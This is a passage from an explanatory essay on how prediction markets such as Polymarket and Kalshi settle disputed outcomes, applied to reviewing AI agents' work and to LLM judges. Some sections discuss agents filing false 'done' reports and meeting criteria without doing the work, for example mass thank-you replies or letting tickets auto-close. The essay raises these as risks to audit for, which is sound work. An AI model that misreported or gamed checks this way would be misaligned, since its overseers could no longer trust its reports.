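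The first challenge resets the market for a new proposal. UMA's token holders eventually rule on the original one, but OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of new contracts that connect Polymarket to the oracle, explains that this ruling closes only the old round. It affects the two people who posted bonds, but not the market. The reset is useful because many bad proposals are merely premature, and a later one can settle the market without waiting for a vote.

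After a second challenge, traders and voters argue on Discord for 24 to 48 hours. Token holders then vote for about 48 hours. Only those who have staked (locked up) their tokens can vote, and their ballots stay encrypted until voting closes. They can back the proposer or the challenger, rule that the proposal came too early, or choose an even split that pays 50 cents on every share.

According to PolymarketGuide, an answer needs 5 million tokens and more than 65% of the staked tokens behind it to pass. UMA's *DVM 2.0* says that a vote that falls short rolls over into another round. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Each time voters rule that a proposal came too early, the market returns to the proposal stage, and OpenZeppelin notes that the contracts don't limit how long this can last.

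### When a challenge pays

The winner of a dispute gets their own bond back plus half of the loser's, according to Polymarket's *Resolution*. The other half goes to UMA, as 0xkowloon's *Market Resolution* explains. With a bond of *B*, a challenger therefore gains *B*/2 if she wins and loses *B* if she doesn't. If her chance of winning is *q*, a challenge pays on average when

*q*(*B*/2) > (1 − *q*)*B*, which simplifies to *q* > 2/3.

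With the usual bond, she stands to gain $375 or lose $750. If the winner took the loser's whole bond, she would need only a 50% chance of winning to break even. But someone could then delay a market for free by proposing and challenging from two accounts, since the losing account would pay the winning one. Under the actual split, each such delay costs $375.

Because of the two-thirds threshold, the lack of a challenge suggests only that no neutral observer was more than two-thirds sure the proposal was wrong. A proposal with a 60% chance of being wrong could still go through, because challenging it would lose money on average.

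Suppose the challenger also holds *n* shares in the market, which pay $1 each if her challenge succeeds and nothing if the proposal stands. Her challenge is profitable on average when *q* is greater than *B*/(1.5*B* + *n*). With 100 shares she needs a 61% chance of winning, but with 10,000 shares she needs only about 7%. If she has to post a second bond to beat a second proposal, the 7% rises to about 12%. The bond therefore does little to stop large traders from challenging a correct proposal, which helps to explain why disputes are concentrated in the biggest markets.

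Small traders have the opposite problem. Osipovich and Kessler describe a Canadian who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah wouldn't agree to a ceasefire. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government, and other traders argued that this counted. The usual bond for challenging a proposal was larger than his entire bet.

A proposer with no shares needs to be much surer than a challenger. She earns $5 if she is right and loses $750 if she is wrong and somebody notices, so she needs to be right more than 99.3% of the time (750/755).

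### What it costs to buy a verdict

Bonds discourage careless proposals and challenges, but they don't protect the vote. According to UMA's older documentation, protecting the vote requires that buying 51% of all UMA tokens cost more than an attacker could earn by corrupting the result.

In May 2026 all the tokens together were worth about $46 million, according to Devor's Barron's article *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (2026). At that price, 51% would have cost about $23.5 million, although such a large purchase would have pushed the price up. An attacker who bought 30 million Yes shares at 10 cents in a market that should settle No would make a $27 million profit if it settled Yes. Few markets could supply that many shares at that price, but some have drawn hundreds of millions of dollars in trading.

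The attacker would also still own the tokens afterwards. If the scandal halved their value, the attack would really cost under $12 million plus any penalties. UMA's condition also covered only the money held in UMA's own contracts, and Polymarket keeps its traders' money in other contracts. The token's price had fallen 98% from its 2021 peak while the sums that depended on its votes had grown, so the margin of safety has been shrinking.

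Large token holders could manipulate a vote without buying more tokens. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of how blockchain-based prediction markets work, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%. An answer needs more than 65% to pass, so the 13 voting together could pass any answer, and the top five could block one.

Penalties don't solve this problem either, because they fall on voters who disagree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Rahman and colleagues compare the vote to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people try to pick the answer others will pick. The system works when the truth is obvious, because the truth is then the easiest answer to agree on. In disputed markets, the truth often isn't obvious, so voters need some other signal to follow.

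Devor found such a signal in a $12 million market on whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump said in the middle of the month that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Ballots were encrypted, but on 29 March a voter with roughly 10% of the vote revealed on Discord that he was voting Yes. Yes shares rose as high as 96.5 cents without fresh news of a conversation. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled No.

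### The Ukraine minerals contract

In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's proposed minerals deal before April, and traders had put about $7 million into it. The two governments had not reached an agreement, and Polymarket had issued a clarification that it was too early to settle the contract. It still settled Yes after a challenge, because a large holder of UMA tokens cast enough votes to sway the result, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

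Rahman and colleagues cite this market as an example of how a large holder can sway others. A voter who sees a large block of tokens back the wrong answer has to choose between voting truthfully and avoiding a penalty.

Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification. It still refused refunds, saying this "wasn't a market failure", although it had once refunded traders after a different vote it considered wrong. The case also contradicts UMA's and Galaxy's statements that voters had never gone against a clarification, unless those statements referred only to the formal notes that Polymarket attaches to a contract.

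### Voters with bets of their own

In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published Osipovich and Kessler's investigation of UMA's voters, which drew on public blockchain records. According to Chepkova's summary, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes. The *Journal* linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome, which no rule forbids.

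Devor's own analysis for Barron's found that conflicts were far more common. In a random sample of 50 markets that went to a vote, 36 (72%) had voters with active bets, and all of those voters voted for the side they had bet on. The gap between 20% and 72% may come from different samples or different ways of linking wallets to accounts. The perfect match between bets and votes doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is No would bet and vote No.

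UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes were too small to change any result. That is reasonable if he means each market would have settled the same way without those votes, but it doesn't address how a voter can influence others by campaigning on Discord. Polymarket argued that penalties discourage votes against "a verifiable outcome", which is least reassuring when people disagree about what can be verified.

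UMA.rocks, a group in the UMA community, removed a voter known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. He admitted to regularly voting on markets in which he held positions, but told the *Journal* that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, because people with money on a question have usually read its rules and followed the news. But traders could share what they know by submitting arguments and evidence, while people with no position voted. Rahman and colleagues suggest drawing a smaller panel of voters for each dispute, possibly by subject, and a larger one on appeal.

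### Limiting who can propose

In August 2025, UMA updated its oracle so that only approved addresses could take the first step of proposing an outcome on Polymarket, although anyone could still challenge a proposal. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy.

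The aim was to stop inexperienced users from proposing too early, which often cost them their bonds and could delay a market for up to four days. Critics objected that the list concentrated power in a small group and that clearer rules would prevent more disputes. The entry standard was also lower than it sounds, because with a $5 reward and a $750 bond, a proposer who was right exactly 95% of the time would lose about $33 per proposal on average if somebody caught every mistake.

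The proposer list probably reduces premature proposals in sports and price markets, where proposers mainly need to wait for the final result. But it doesn't change the token vote, so a large holder who wants a false Yes can still challenge a listed proposer's correct No and then outvote everyone else.

According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can still propose a result. But OpenZeppelin's July 2026 review describes an oracle with proposer lists that managers can set for individual markets, so the documentation is probably simplified or out of date on this point. The review also shows that the system now relies much less on an open crowd. UMA's operators open each request and choose its bond and challenge period, and approved resolvers make results final. If the process gets stuck, an administrator or arbitrator on Polymarket's side can enter the result directly.

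### Staff, committees and data feeds

Kota calls settlement by Kalshi's own staff and review committee fast and accountable, but argues that it requires trust in one company and can't handle the thousands of simultaneous markets that blockchain platforms run. The objection about scale looks weaker now that Kalshi has overtaken Polymarket in trading volume. The objection about trust is still serious, because when a contract fails, the company that wrote it also decides how it settles. A Kalshi spokesperson told Devor that its contracts cover "all possible event scenarios", but the Cardi B market showed that they don't.

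Kalshi does not bet against its customers, so it has less reason than a bookmaker to avoid paying out. It still has a reputation and a licence to protect, and it earns fees from trading. Its advantage over UMA is that a trader who feels cheated knows whom to complain to, and a federal regulator has the exchange's rules on file. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve, but traders are contesting the process in court. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

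For some important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council to decide the outcome in place of its administrators. The council is either one person or an odd-numbered panel that decides by majority vote. Forecasters know in advance whose judgement will count, although having a council doesn't make a vague question clear.

Automated feeds avoid personal judgement at the moment of settlement. In May 2026 Hyperliquid, a blockchain exchange, began offering contracts that its own network settles with automated newsfeed software, according to The Defiant. One analyst argued that this would solve disputes like the one over Strategy's bitcoin sale. It probably would not have helped in that case, because software could have read the company's filing as soon as it came out but would still have needed a rule on whether a disclosure on 1 June counted.

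A feed can also report a manipulated fact accurately. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found signs of traders manipulating the price of bitcoin just before short-term contracts settled. Polymarket's price bets use an average over a period instead of a single price, so a trader has to distort the price for longer to change the result.

| | Speed | Main cost | Who answers for a mistake | Conflict of interest |
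|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA's oracle | Two hours if nobody objects, four to six days with a vote | Bonds, rewards and delay | Mostly anonymous voters | Voters may have bets |
| Kalshi's staff and committee | Fast when the source is clear | Trained staff | Kalshi, under a federal regulator | The company judges its own wording |
| Metaculus's administrators and councils | Depends on the question | Staff and panel time | Metaculus | Small, as no stakes change hands |
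| Automated feed | Almost immediate | Setting up the feed | Whoever chose or runs the feed | Traders may influence the data |

For most agent tasks, Kalshi's arrangement is the easiest to copy, with a named source for routine checks and a named person for unclear cases. Language models can do some of the routine checking, though they also make errors. A token vote is of little use for a task such as correcting invoices, but the steps that come before it are worth copying.

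### Treating "done" as a proposal

An agent's report of "done" can start a review instead of ending the task. The agent attaches the evidence the criterion requires and takes no irreversible action until the review is over. For example, an agent that has prepared 200 invoices would submit them for checking before sending any to customers.

The reviewer should have no stake in the answer. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing by Friday has a reason to accept poor work, and so does an agent that earns a reward for passing its own check. The people who know a task best often also want it finished. They can explain the work to the reviewer without having a vote.

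How long a review window needs to be depends on who is watching. Two hours is enough on Polymarket partly because, as PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes, experienced users and bot operators follow every new proposal. A shop owner who receives a report at 11 p.m. needs until the next working day to review it.

The reset after a first challenge also transfers well. The first rejection goes back to the agent with a reason, and it gets one chance to fix the work. A second rejection goes to a person who can decide. This keeps the agent and the reviewer from arguing forever, and it saves the more expensive judge for the few cases that need one. The instructions might read:

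> When you think the invoices meet the criterion, send "done" and the evidence to Sam. Do not send any invoices to customers yet. Sam will accept or reject the work by 5 p.m. on the next working day and give a reason for any rejection. You may correct the work and resubmit it once. If Sam rejects it again, Priya will decide within two working days. If either misses a deadline, the work is not accepted, and you should notify both.

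The last sentence prevents the open-ended delay that OpenZeppelin found in Polymarket's contracts. It also makes silence count as a refusal, the reverse of the optimistic rule. That is safer here because an invoice is hard to take back once a customer has it. Acceptance by silence would be fine for a draft that only Sam will read.

In training, a developer can get an effect similar to a bond's by auditing an agent's reports at random and penalizing false ones. Suppose a false "done" earns 1 if nobody catches it and loses *L* if an audit does, while an honest "not finished" earns 0. If the developer audits a share *a* of the reports and audits catch every false report they check, a false report earns (1 − *a*) − *aL* on average, which is below 0 when *a* is greater than 1/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 9, the developer has to audit more than 10% of reports, or more than 12.5% if audits catch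 only 80% of the false reports they check.

A heavier penalty would allow fewer audits, but it can also make an agent too cautious. With a penalty of 99 and audits of 10%, an agent gains by reporting "done" only if it is more than 90% confident that it succeeded. It would hold back a lot of good work, just as a $750 bond deters anyone who is only fairly sure of a result.

Penalizing an agent already in everyday use usually doesn't change how it behaves, but the owner can still audit its reports to estimate how often they are wrong. If 5% of the reports were false, the chance of finding no false ones in a random sample of 59 would be less than 5%. An owner who checks such a sample thoroughly and finds no errors can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the reports are false.

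### When nobody has a reason to object

An agent's false report may harm only a client who is too busy to check it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and the client opens one report in five and spots 80% of the false ones she opens. She catches 8 false reports and accepts the other 42. The error rate among accepted reports is 4.2%, only slightly below the 5% without a review window.

In this situation, nobody objects during the review window, so the penalty for losing a challenge never applies and no case reaches the person named for escalation. Random audits and automatic checks still work because they happen whether or not anyone is suspicious. A client can also require explicit acceptance, as the invoice instructions do, although a tired reviewer may click "accept" without reading.

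Another remedy is for a company to pay a reviewer for each fault that a second person confirms. To discourage trivial complaints, it could deduct money for each objection that fails. If a failed objection costs twice what a successful one earns, as on Polymarket, the reviewer can expect to gain from objecting only when more than two-thirds sure. That threshold is too high for work such as moving patients' records, where a 30% chance of an error deserves attention. If a failed objection costs only a quarter of what a successful one earns, the threshold falls to 20%.

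Even a paid reviewer may stop checking reports after months of good ones. The company can test for this by occasionally submitting a report with a deliberate fault to see whether the reviewer catches it.

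## Language models as judges of whether a condition was met

Careful checking by people is slow. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to settle 100 questions, which took an average of 13 minutes each even with AI help. UMA's automated resolver costs about half a cent per question, according to Kota. At that price, a client could check every report an agent makes instead of a sample, if the verdicts are good enough.

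### Automatic resolvers

UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that its first attempt at an automated proposer searched the web and was right about 60% of the time. In its successor, the Optimistic Truth Bot, a router sends questions about prices and scores to a program that fetches the number directly from an exchange or a sports data service, and sends most others to a language model that searches the web. An "overseer" then checks the answer and can reject it or rule that it is too early to say, in which case the bot waits five minutes and tries again. UMA reported that the bot was about 78% accurate, or 95% excluding premature and ambiguous cases. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports 99.3% accuracy for sports and asset prices alone. In mid-2025 the bot was still only publishing recommendations, and people made the proposals.

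The overseer also checks each answer against the market price and rejects it if the price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite answer, according to UMA's *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (2025). This catches faulty data, but it also gives traders influence over the judge. When Yes shares peaked at 96.5 cents in the market on Trump and Xi, the overseer would have rejected No, the answer that eventually won. In *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* (2026), Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchains, says it is building a resolver for subjective questions that will combine AI models with data on traders' open orders. Traders could influence that resolver too.

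Chainlink researchers Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) had already tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each with more than $100,000 in trading. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that the model was right 89.3% of the time overall, with 99.7% in sport, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics. It had trouble with questions about timing, such as whether one announcement came before another, and did better when the researchers rewrote questions with explicit dates. Kota points out that the researchers didn't exclude events the model might have seen in training, and that heavily traded events get unusually thorough press coverage.

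Bosse and colleagues did better, with about 95% accuracy, partly because they discarded doubtful questions in advance. Their agents wrote 14,073 questions about future events, and other agents checked each one for quality and ambiguity, and for whether a model could resolve it. Only 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro then resolved them, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker when they disagreed.

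The system made four errors on the 100 questions that the forecaster checked. It got two plainly wrong, and it failed to annul two of the three that the forecaster annulled. Without Opus, it would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, because the Gemini agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. A judge like this may be reliable on ordinary questions and still give a confident Yes or No when a question has no valid answer.

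### Agreement with disputed rulings

Wen and colleagues tested five language models on harder cases, 259 settled Polymarket markets that traders had disputed. They gave the models web search and the platform's rules, and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. They asked each model three times and took its majority answer as its verdict.

DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result in 89.58% of the markets, Qwen Max in 89.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%. GPT-4o agreed in 78.38%, and a version of it built for web search in only 71.43%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 249 markets but agreed with the final result in only 231, so in at least 18 markets it repeated an answer that UMA's process rejected. Asking the same model again can show that its answer is consistent without showing that it is right.

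These figures measure agreement with UMA, whose rulings can be wrong. In the Ukraine minerals market, a model that correctly reported that there was no deal would have counted as disagreeing. Suppose UMA is right in 90% of disputed markets and a model agrees with it in 90%. The model's accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if it disagrees only where UMA is right, to 100%, if it disagrees only where UMA is wrong.

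The sample is also easier than it sounds. In Wen and colleagues' example of a typical dispute, someone challenges the first proposed result, but no one challenges the second, so it becomes final without a token vote. In many such markets, the first proposal was probably just premature and the answer was obvious by the time of the second. The models were also only told not to use later information, and their search tools could still return articles about the outcome, which may have helped them further.

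Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the disputed markets settled Yes and how many No, which makes the lower scores hard to interpret. About 71% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved No. If the disputed markets split the same way, a program that always answered No would have matched the weakest model.

### Three models, with and without a debate

Kota tested whether several models together judge better than one. He took 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed after the start of May 2025 and used Kalshi's settlements as the correct answers. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources, and every model received the same set. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in his text and GPT-4o in his tables. Each had to answer Yes or No and state its confidence.

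| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

Weighted voting got only about 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone. In the debate version, each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning, and could then change its answer. Kota blames the debate's poor result on confident but wrong arguments persuading models to drop correct answers. A plausible reading of ambiguous news is harder to refute than arithmetic, which can be checked line by line.

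Persuasion can explain only part of the drop. The debate version got 81 fewer questions right than a simple majority vote. The models changed 45 correct answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of two correct answers. Even if every harmful change had reversed a majority and no helpful change had, persuasion would account for only 45 of the 81.

Most of the debate version's extra errors arose before the models read each other's arguments. In that version, all three models initially agreed on a wrong answer about 198 times, compared with 114 times in the version without debate. The two versions used different prompts, and the debate prompt told models to decide "based only on the evidence provided". That may have made them answer No whenever the sources didn't mention the outcome. Kota's experiment therefore shows that debate brought no benefit, but the wording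 of the instructions probably caused most of the extra errors.

Kota sorts the errors into five types.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The sources listed *Saturday Night Live* hosts but left out Glen Powell, so all three models said he hadn't hosted |
| Confusion about time | The sources held only old forecasts for the S&P 500 share index, and the models concluded that it had never passed the threshold |
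| Invention | Asked whether the word "Star" appeared on a Taylor Swift album, one model decided that the question was about a performer called Star |
| Shared bias | The sources implied Medicaid cuts above $800 billion, but all three models said No because none confirmed that the bill had become law |
| Persuasion | A model gave up a correct answer after reading another model's argument |

In the first two examples, and arguably the fourth, the models mistakenly treated the absence of a report as evidence that the event hadn't happened. They had to answer Yes or No, with no option to flag the sources as inadequate.

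Among subjects with at least 20 questions, weighted voting did worst on companies (58.0%), cryptocurrency (66.1%) and economics (66.7%). It did best on financial markets (93.3%) and sport (92.9%). Some of the weak results are avoidable. A question about bitcoin's price at a particular moment is hard to answer from news articles but easy with a price feed, so UMA's bot sends such questions to a program.

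### Why extra judges add so little

If three judges are each right 82% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.914

Kota's three models should therefore have reached about 91.4%, but their majority vote reached 82.93%. They often failed on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

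A standard formula treats *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Kota's models had an average correlation of 0.60, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to larger panels and finds that they level off at between two and three independent judges, with almost no benefit from adding a sixth judge or more.

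The models tested by Kota and by Wen and colleagues are old or small by late-2026 standards. Newer models are more accurate, but their mistakes still overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini. Using judges from several companies therefore did little to make their errors independent. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent votes. Adding five open-weight models, which had different weaknesses, raised this to 3.83, although the panel with more independent votes didn't always have the most accurate majority.

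Those tests asked models to pick the better of two answers, not to check whether a condition holds, but the practical advice probably carries over. A second judge helps most when it works differently from the first, for example by running a program or searching for its own sources. Vass and colleagues also worried about relying on consensus, because models increasingly share training data.

Even a new prompt can help a little. Two of Bosse and colleagues' three Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions, while the third had different instructions and disagreed with each of them on at least 100. A reviewer can use the extra disagreements to find questions to check, though more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy.

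### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Disagreement among the three models was Kota's best predictor of an error. When all three gave the same answer without debating, they were right 88.34% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time, and the models' stated confidence hardly helped distinguish correct majorities from incorrect ones.

Confidence was much more useful when the models agreed. On 563 questions, all three gave the same answer and their average confidence was above 0.91, the median for the whole set. They were right on all but 12 of these (97.87%). Kota therefore proposes settling such questions, 47% of the total, automatically and sending the rest to people. At 13 minutes each, people would need about 136 hours to check the remaining 626 questions, compared with 258 hours for the whole set.

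The rule needs both parts, because sending only split votes to a person would have missed 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors, where all three models agreed on the wrong answer. Kota also found the confidence threshold using the same questions he used to measure its accuracy, so anyone adopting the rule should test it on fresh cases first. The threshold may not suit a different model, which could report 0.95 confidence for much less reliable answers.

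As a next step, Kota proposes letting models abstain. If two models abstain and one answers Yes, the case goes to a person instead of passing on a single vote. This would catch some of the unanimous errors, as long as the models abstain when their evidence is weak. Bosse and colleagues' results suggest that some models would rarely abstain.

### Grading everyday work

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade agents on everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges. The agents worked in folders full of realistic clutter, including outdated notices and phishing emails. Of the 100 tasks, 90 had rubrics, with 721 criteria in total. Some criteria covered whether the work was correct, and others whether the agent had avoided something harmful or forbidden. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, inspected the finished work and assessed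 one criterion at a time, without seeing the reference answer.

To check the judge, people graded a sample of the same decisions without knowing its verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 250 of 278 decisions, or 89.9%. Both sides passed most criteria, so two judges who passed criteria at random at those rates would still agree about 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.75.

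The judge's pass verdicts were more reliable than its fail verdicts. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. For criteria about harmful or forbidden actions, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails, although 17 cases are too few for a precise rate. If a fail verdict triggers a drastic step, such as discarding a day's work, a person should confirm it first. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the 19 models tested, and Koc and colleagues don't report whether it graded its own work more generously.

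An attempt passed only if it met every criterion, and the tasks with rubrics had about eight criteria each. If an agent meets each of eight criteria 90% of the time, and its failures are unrelated, it passes 43% of its attempts. Agents averaged 42.9% over 84,600 attempts. Real failures tend to occur together, so this calculation is only approximate, but a low pass rate doesn't mean that most of the work was bad.

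The judge's mistakes also compound across a task's criteria. If it wrongly fails 2% of met criteria, it will reject about 15% of flawless work on tasks with eight criteria. Koc and colleagues compared the judge with people only on single criteria, so they don't know how often it judged a whole task correctly.

All-or-nothing grading makes sense when every criterion is essential. In one task, an agent had to choose a restaurant for four friends, one of whom was allergic to shellfish. A recommendation that ignores the allergy but meets the other eight of nine criteria is useless, yet averaging the criteria would give it 89%. Across the benchmark, 11% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion failed at least one criterion about harmful or forbidden actions. A grader who checked only the answer would have accepted them.

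In the same restaurant task, one inessential criterion caused most of the failures. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agents hadn't named all the required files. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

The user had asked for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". The rubric expanded this into five records: a group chat, a calendar, a list of past restaurant bills, the booking confirmation and a list of vouchers. An agent could reasonably have thought that only two or three of them were decisive. The criterion was also met only if the agent named all five, so an agent that named each file 80% of the time would meet it in only about a third of its attempts (0.8⁵).

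### Writing criteria that a model can judge

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to book a hotel for a sales meeting, and the criterion is "The hotel is properly booked and everyone has the details". A model judging the result could pass it because a booking exists, or fail it because one person's email is missing, and the manager wouldn't know which part decided the verdict. The criterion is easier to judge if it is split into separate claims, each with its own evidence.

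| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The hotel has confirmed ten single rooms for the nights of 4 and 5 March | The hotel's confirmation email |
| The total price, including tax, is no more than $3,000 | The hotel's confirmation email |
| The agent has emailed the hotel's address to all ten people on the attendee list | The attendee list and the sent-mail folder |

A program can compare the price with the limit and the recipients with the list, so the model only has to interpret the hotel's email. The manager should include a requirement only if she would reject work that didn't meet it. She might like the agent to mention the hotel's parking, but that belongs in a separate list of comments that doesn't affect the verdict.

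The judge also needs instructions for cases it can't decide:

> Judge each criterion separately, using only the evidence named beside it. Answer "met" or "not met" and quote the line that shows it. If the evidence is missing or doesn't settle the point, answer "can't tell" and say what you would need to see. The sent-mail folder is complete, so if an email isn't there, the agent didn't send it. The work passes if every criterion is met. Send everything else to Dana, who will decide.

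The sentence about the sent-mail folder addresses the mistake Kota's models kept making. A missing record proves that something didn't happen only if the source would have recorded it had it happened. A sent-mail folder normally meets that test, but ten articles from a search engine don't. The judge can't always tell the difference, so whoever writes the criterion should specify which sources are complete.

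## Conditions that can be met without doing the work

Suppose a shop asks an agent to make sure that every customer who wrote in this week has received a reply, and the agent sends all 300 of them "Thank you for your message." The customers have clearly received replies, so there is no dispute for a tighter definition of "customer" or "reply" to settle. The problem is that the criterion can be met with almost no work. To find this problem, a writer has to look for the laziest way to satisfy the criterion's only reading, rather than for a second reading, as she would when checking whether it is clear.

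Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* describes two forms of this fault. One is the "spurious resolution", an edge case that fits the wording but not the intention, as the thank-you messages do. Another example comes from a forecasting question about whether an incident in the South China Sea, which several countries claim, would cause deaths. A fatal accident in which a warship ran over a fishing boat would have counted, although the asker presumably cared about conflict between states.

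A "trivial pathway" is an unrelated cause that decides the outcome regardless of the causes the asker cared about. The guide's example is a question about when an AI system would play the video game Angry Birds better than any human, without hardcoded knowledge. So few people entered the yearly competition that the answer depended on whether anyone with money and skill would bother to enter, rather than on the question's apparent subject, how hard it is for machines to reason about physics. Similarly, an agent could meet the criterion "fewer than 50 support tickets are open on Friday" by ignoring customers if the help-desk software closes any ticket after 14 days of silence.

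A forecaster who spots a trivial way to meet a condition can usually only predict whether someone will use it, but an agent can use it itself. The market cases most like agent tasks are therefore those in which a participant could influence the result.

### People who control the outcome

On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words would come up during the call, in a market that Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts at $84,000. The rules were clear, and his reading the words satisfied them. Investors could use such a "mention market" to judge which subjects a company is likely to discuss, but Armstrong's list had nothing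 to do with Coinbase's business that quarter. Reading it out made the contract useless as a forecast, whether or not he had bet on it himself.

George Santos, a former congressman, traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026 while posting misleading statements about his plans. *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*, from The Block, reports that while he held Yes shares, for example, he posted about what he should wear, and the Yes price rose within hours. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, settled with him in July, and he neither admitted nor denied its findings. It was the regulator's first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* (Randall, 2026) reports that he returned profits of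 $17,569.98, paid a penalty of $17,500 and accepted a three-year trading ban.

### Five-minute bets on bitcoin

On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract whose Up shares pay $1 each if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. Until August, it settled on a single price reading at each end of the window. A trader with enough money can move bitcoin's price for a few seconds, so someone holding Up shares could buy bitcoin just before the window closed, push the price above its starting level, and collect the payout. She would probably lose a little on the bitcoin when the price fell back, but could gain much more on the shares.

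Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this in trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared trading before Polymarket offered short contracts, while it offered only 15-minute and four-hour ones, and after it launched five-minute ones. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so they could also calculate each wallet's profits.

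After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. In the roughly 6% of windows where the bet was so nearly even that a small push could decide it, the rise was 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news would have moved the price for longer.

Dai and colleagues then classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When late trading in these windows went against a side that the market gave a 90% to 100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as belonging to manipulators. Over two months, those wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while retail traders lost $7.6 million there. The manipulators' wallets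 broke even in the other windows.

Dai and colleagues argue against hedging as an innocent explanation for the late trading. A dealer who has sold Up shares can buy bitcoin to cover the risk, but they say the dealer would build up that position gradually, not in one burst at the end. There is also almost nothing left to hedge when one side is almost certain to win, yet late trading still overturned many of those bets.

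Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Heavy late buying moves the price whatever the buyer's motive, so windows chosen for heavy late trading would contain more upsets even if everyone were honest. Dai and colleagues also identified the manipulators by their profits, so some of the 821 may just have been lucky. The comparison between contracts is more convincing. At the close of the 15-minute contract, which settled by the same rule, late trading rose by only about 7%, with no reversal afterwards.

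Two proposed remedies are a longer contract and a settlement price averaged over a window. A longer contract gives ordinary trading more time to move the price away from its starting level, so a last-second push decides fewer bets. With a 60-second average, a push in only the last ten seconds moves the settlement price a sixth as much.

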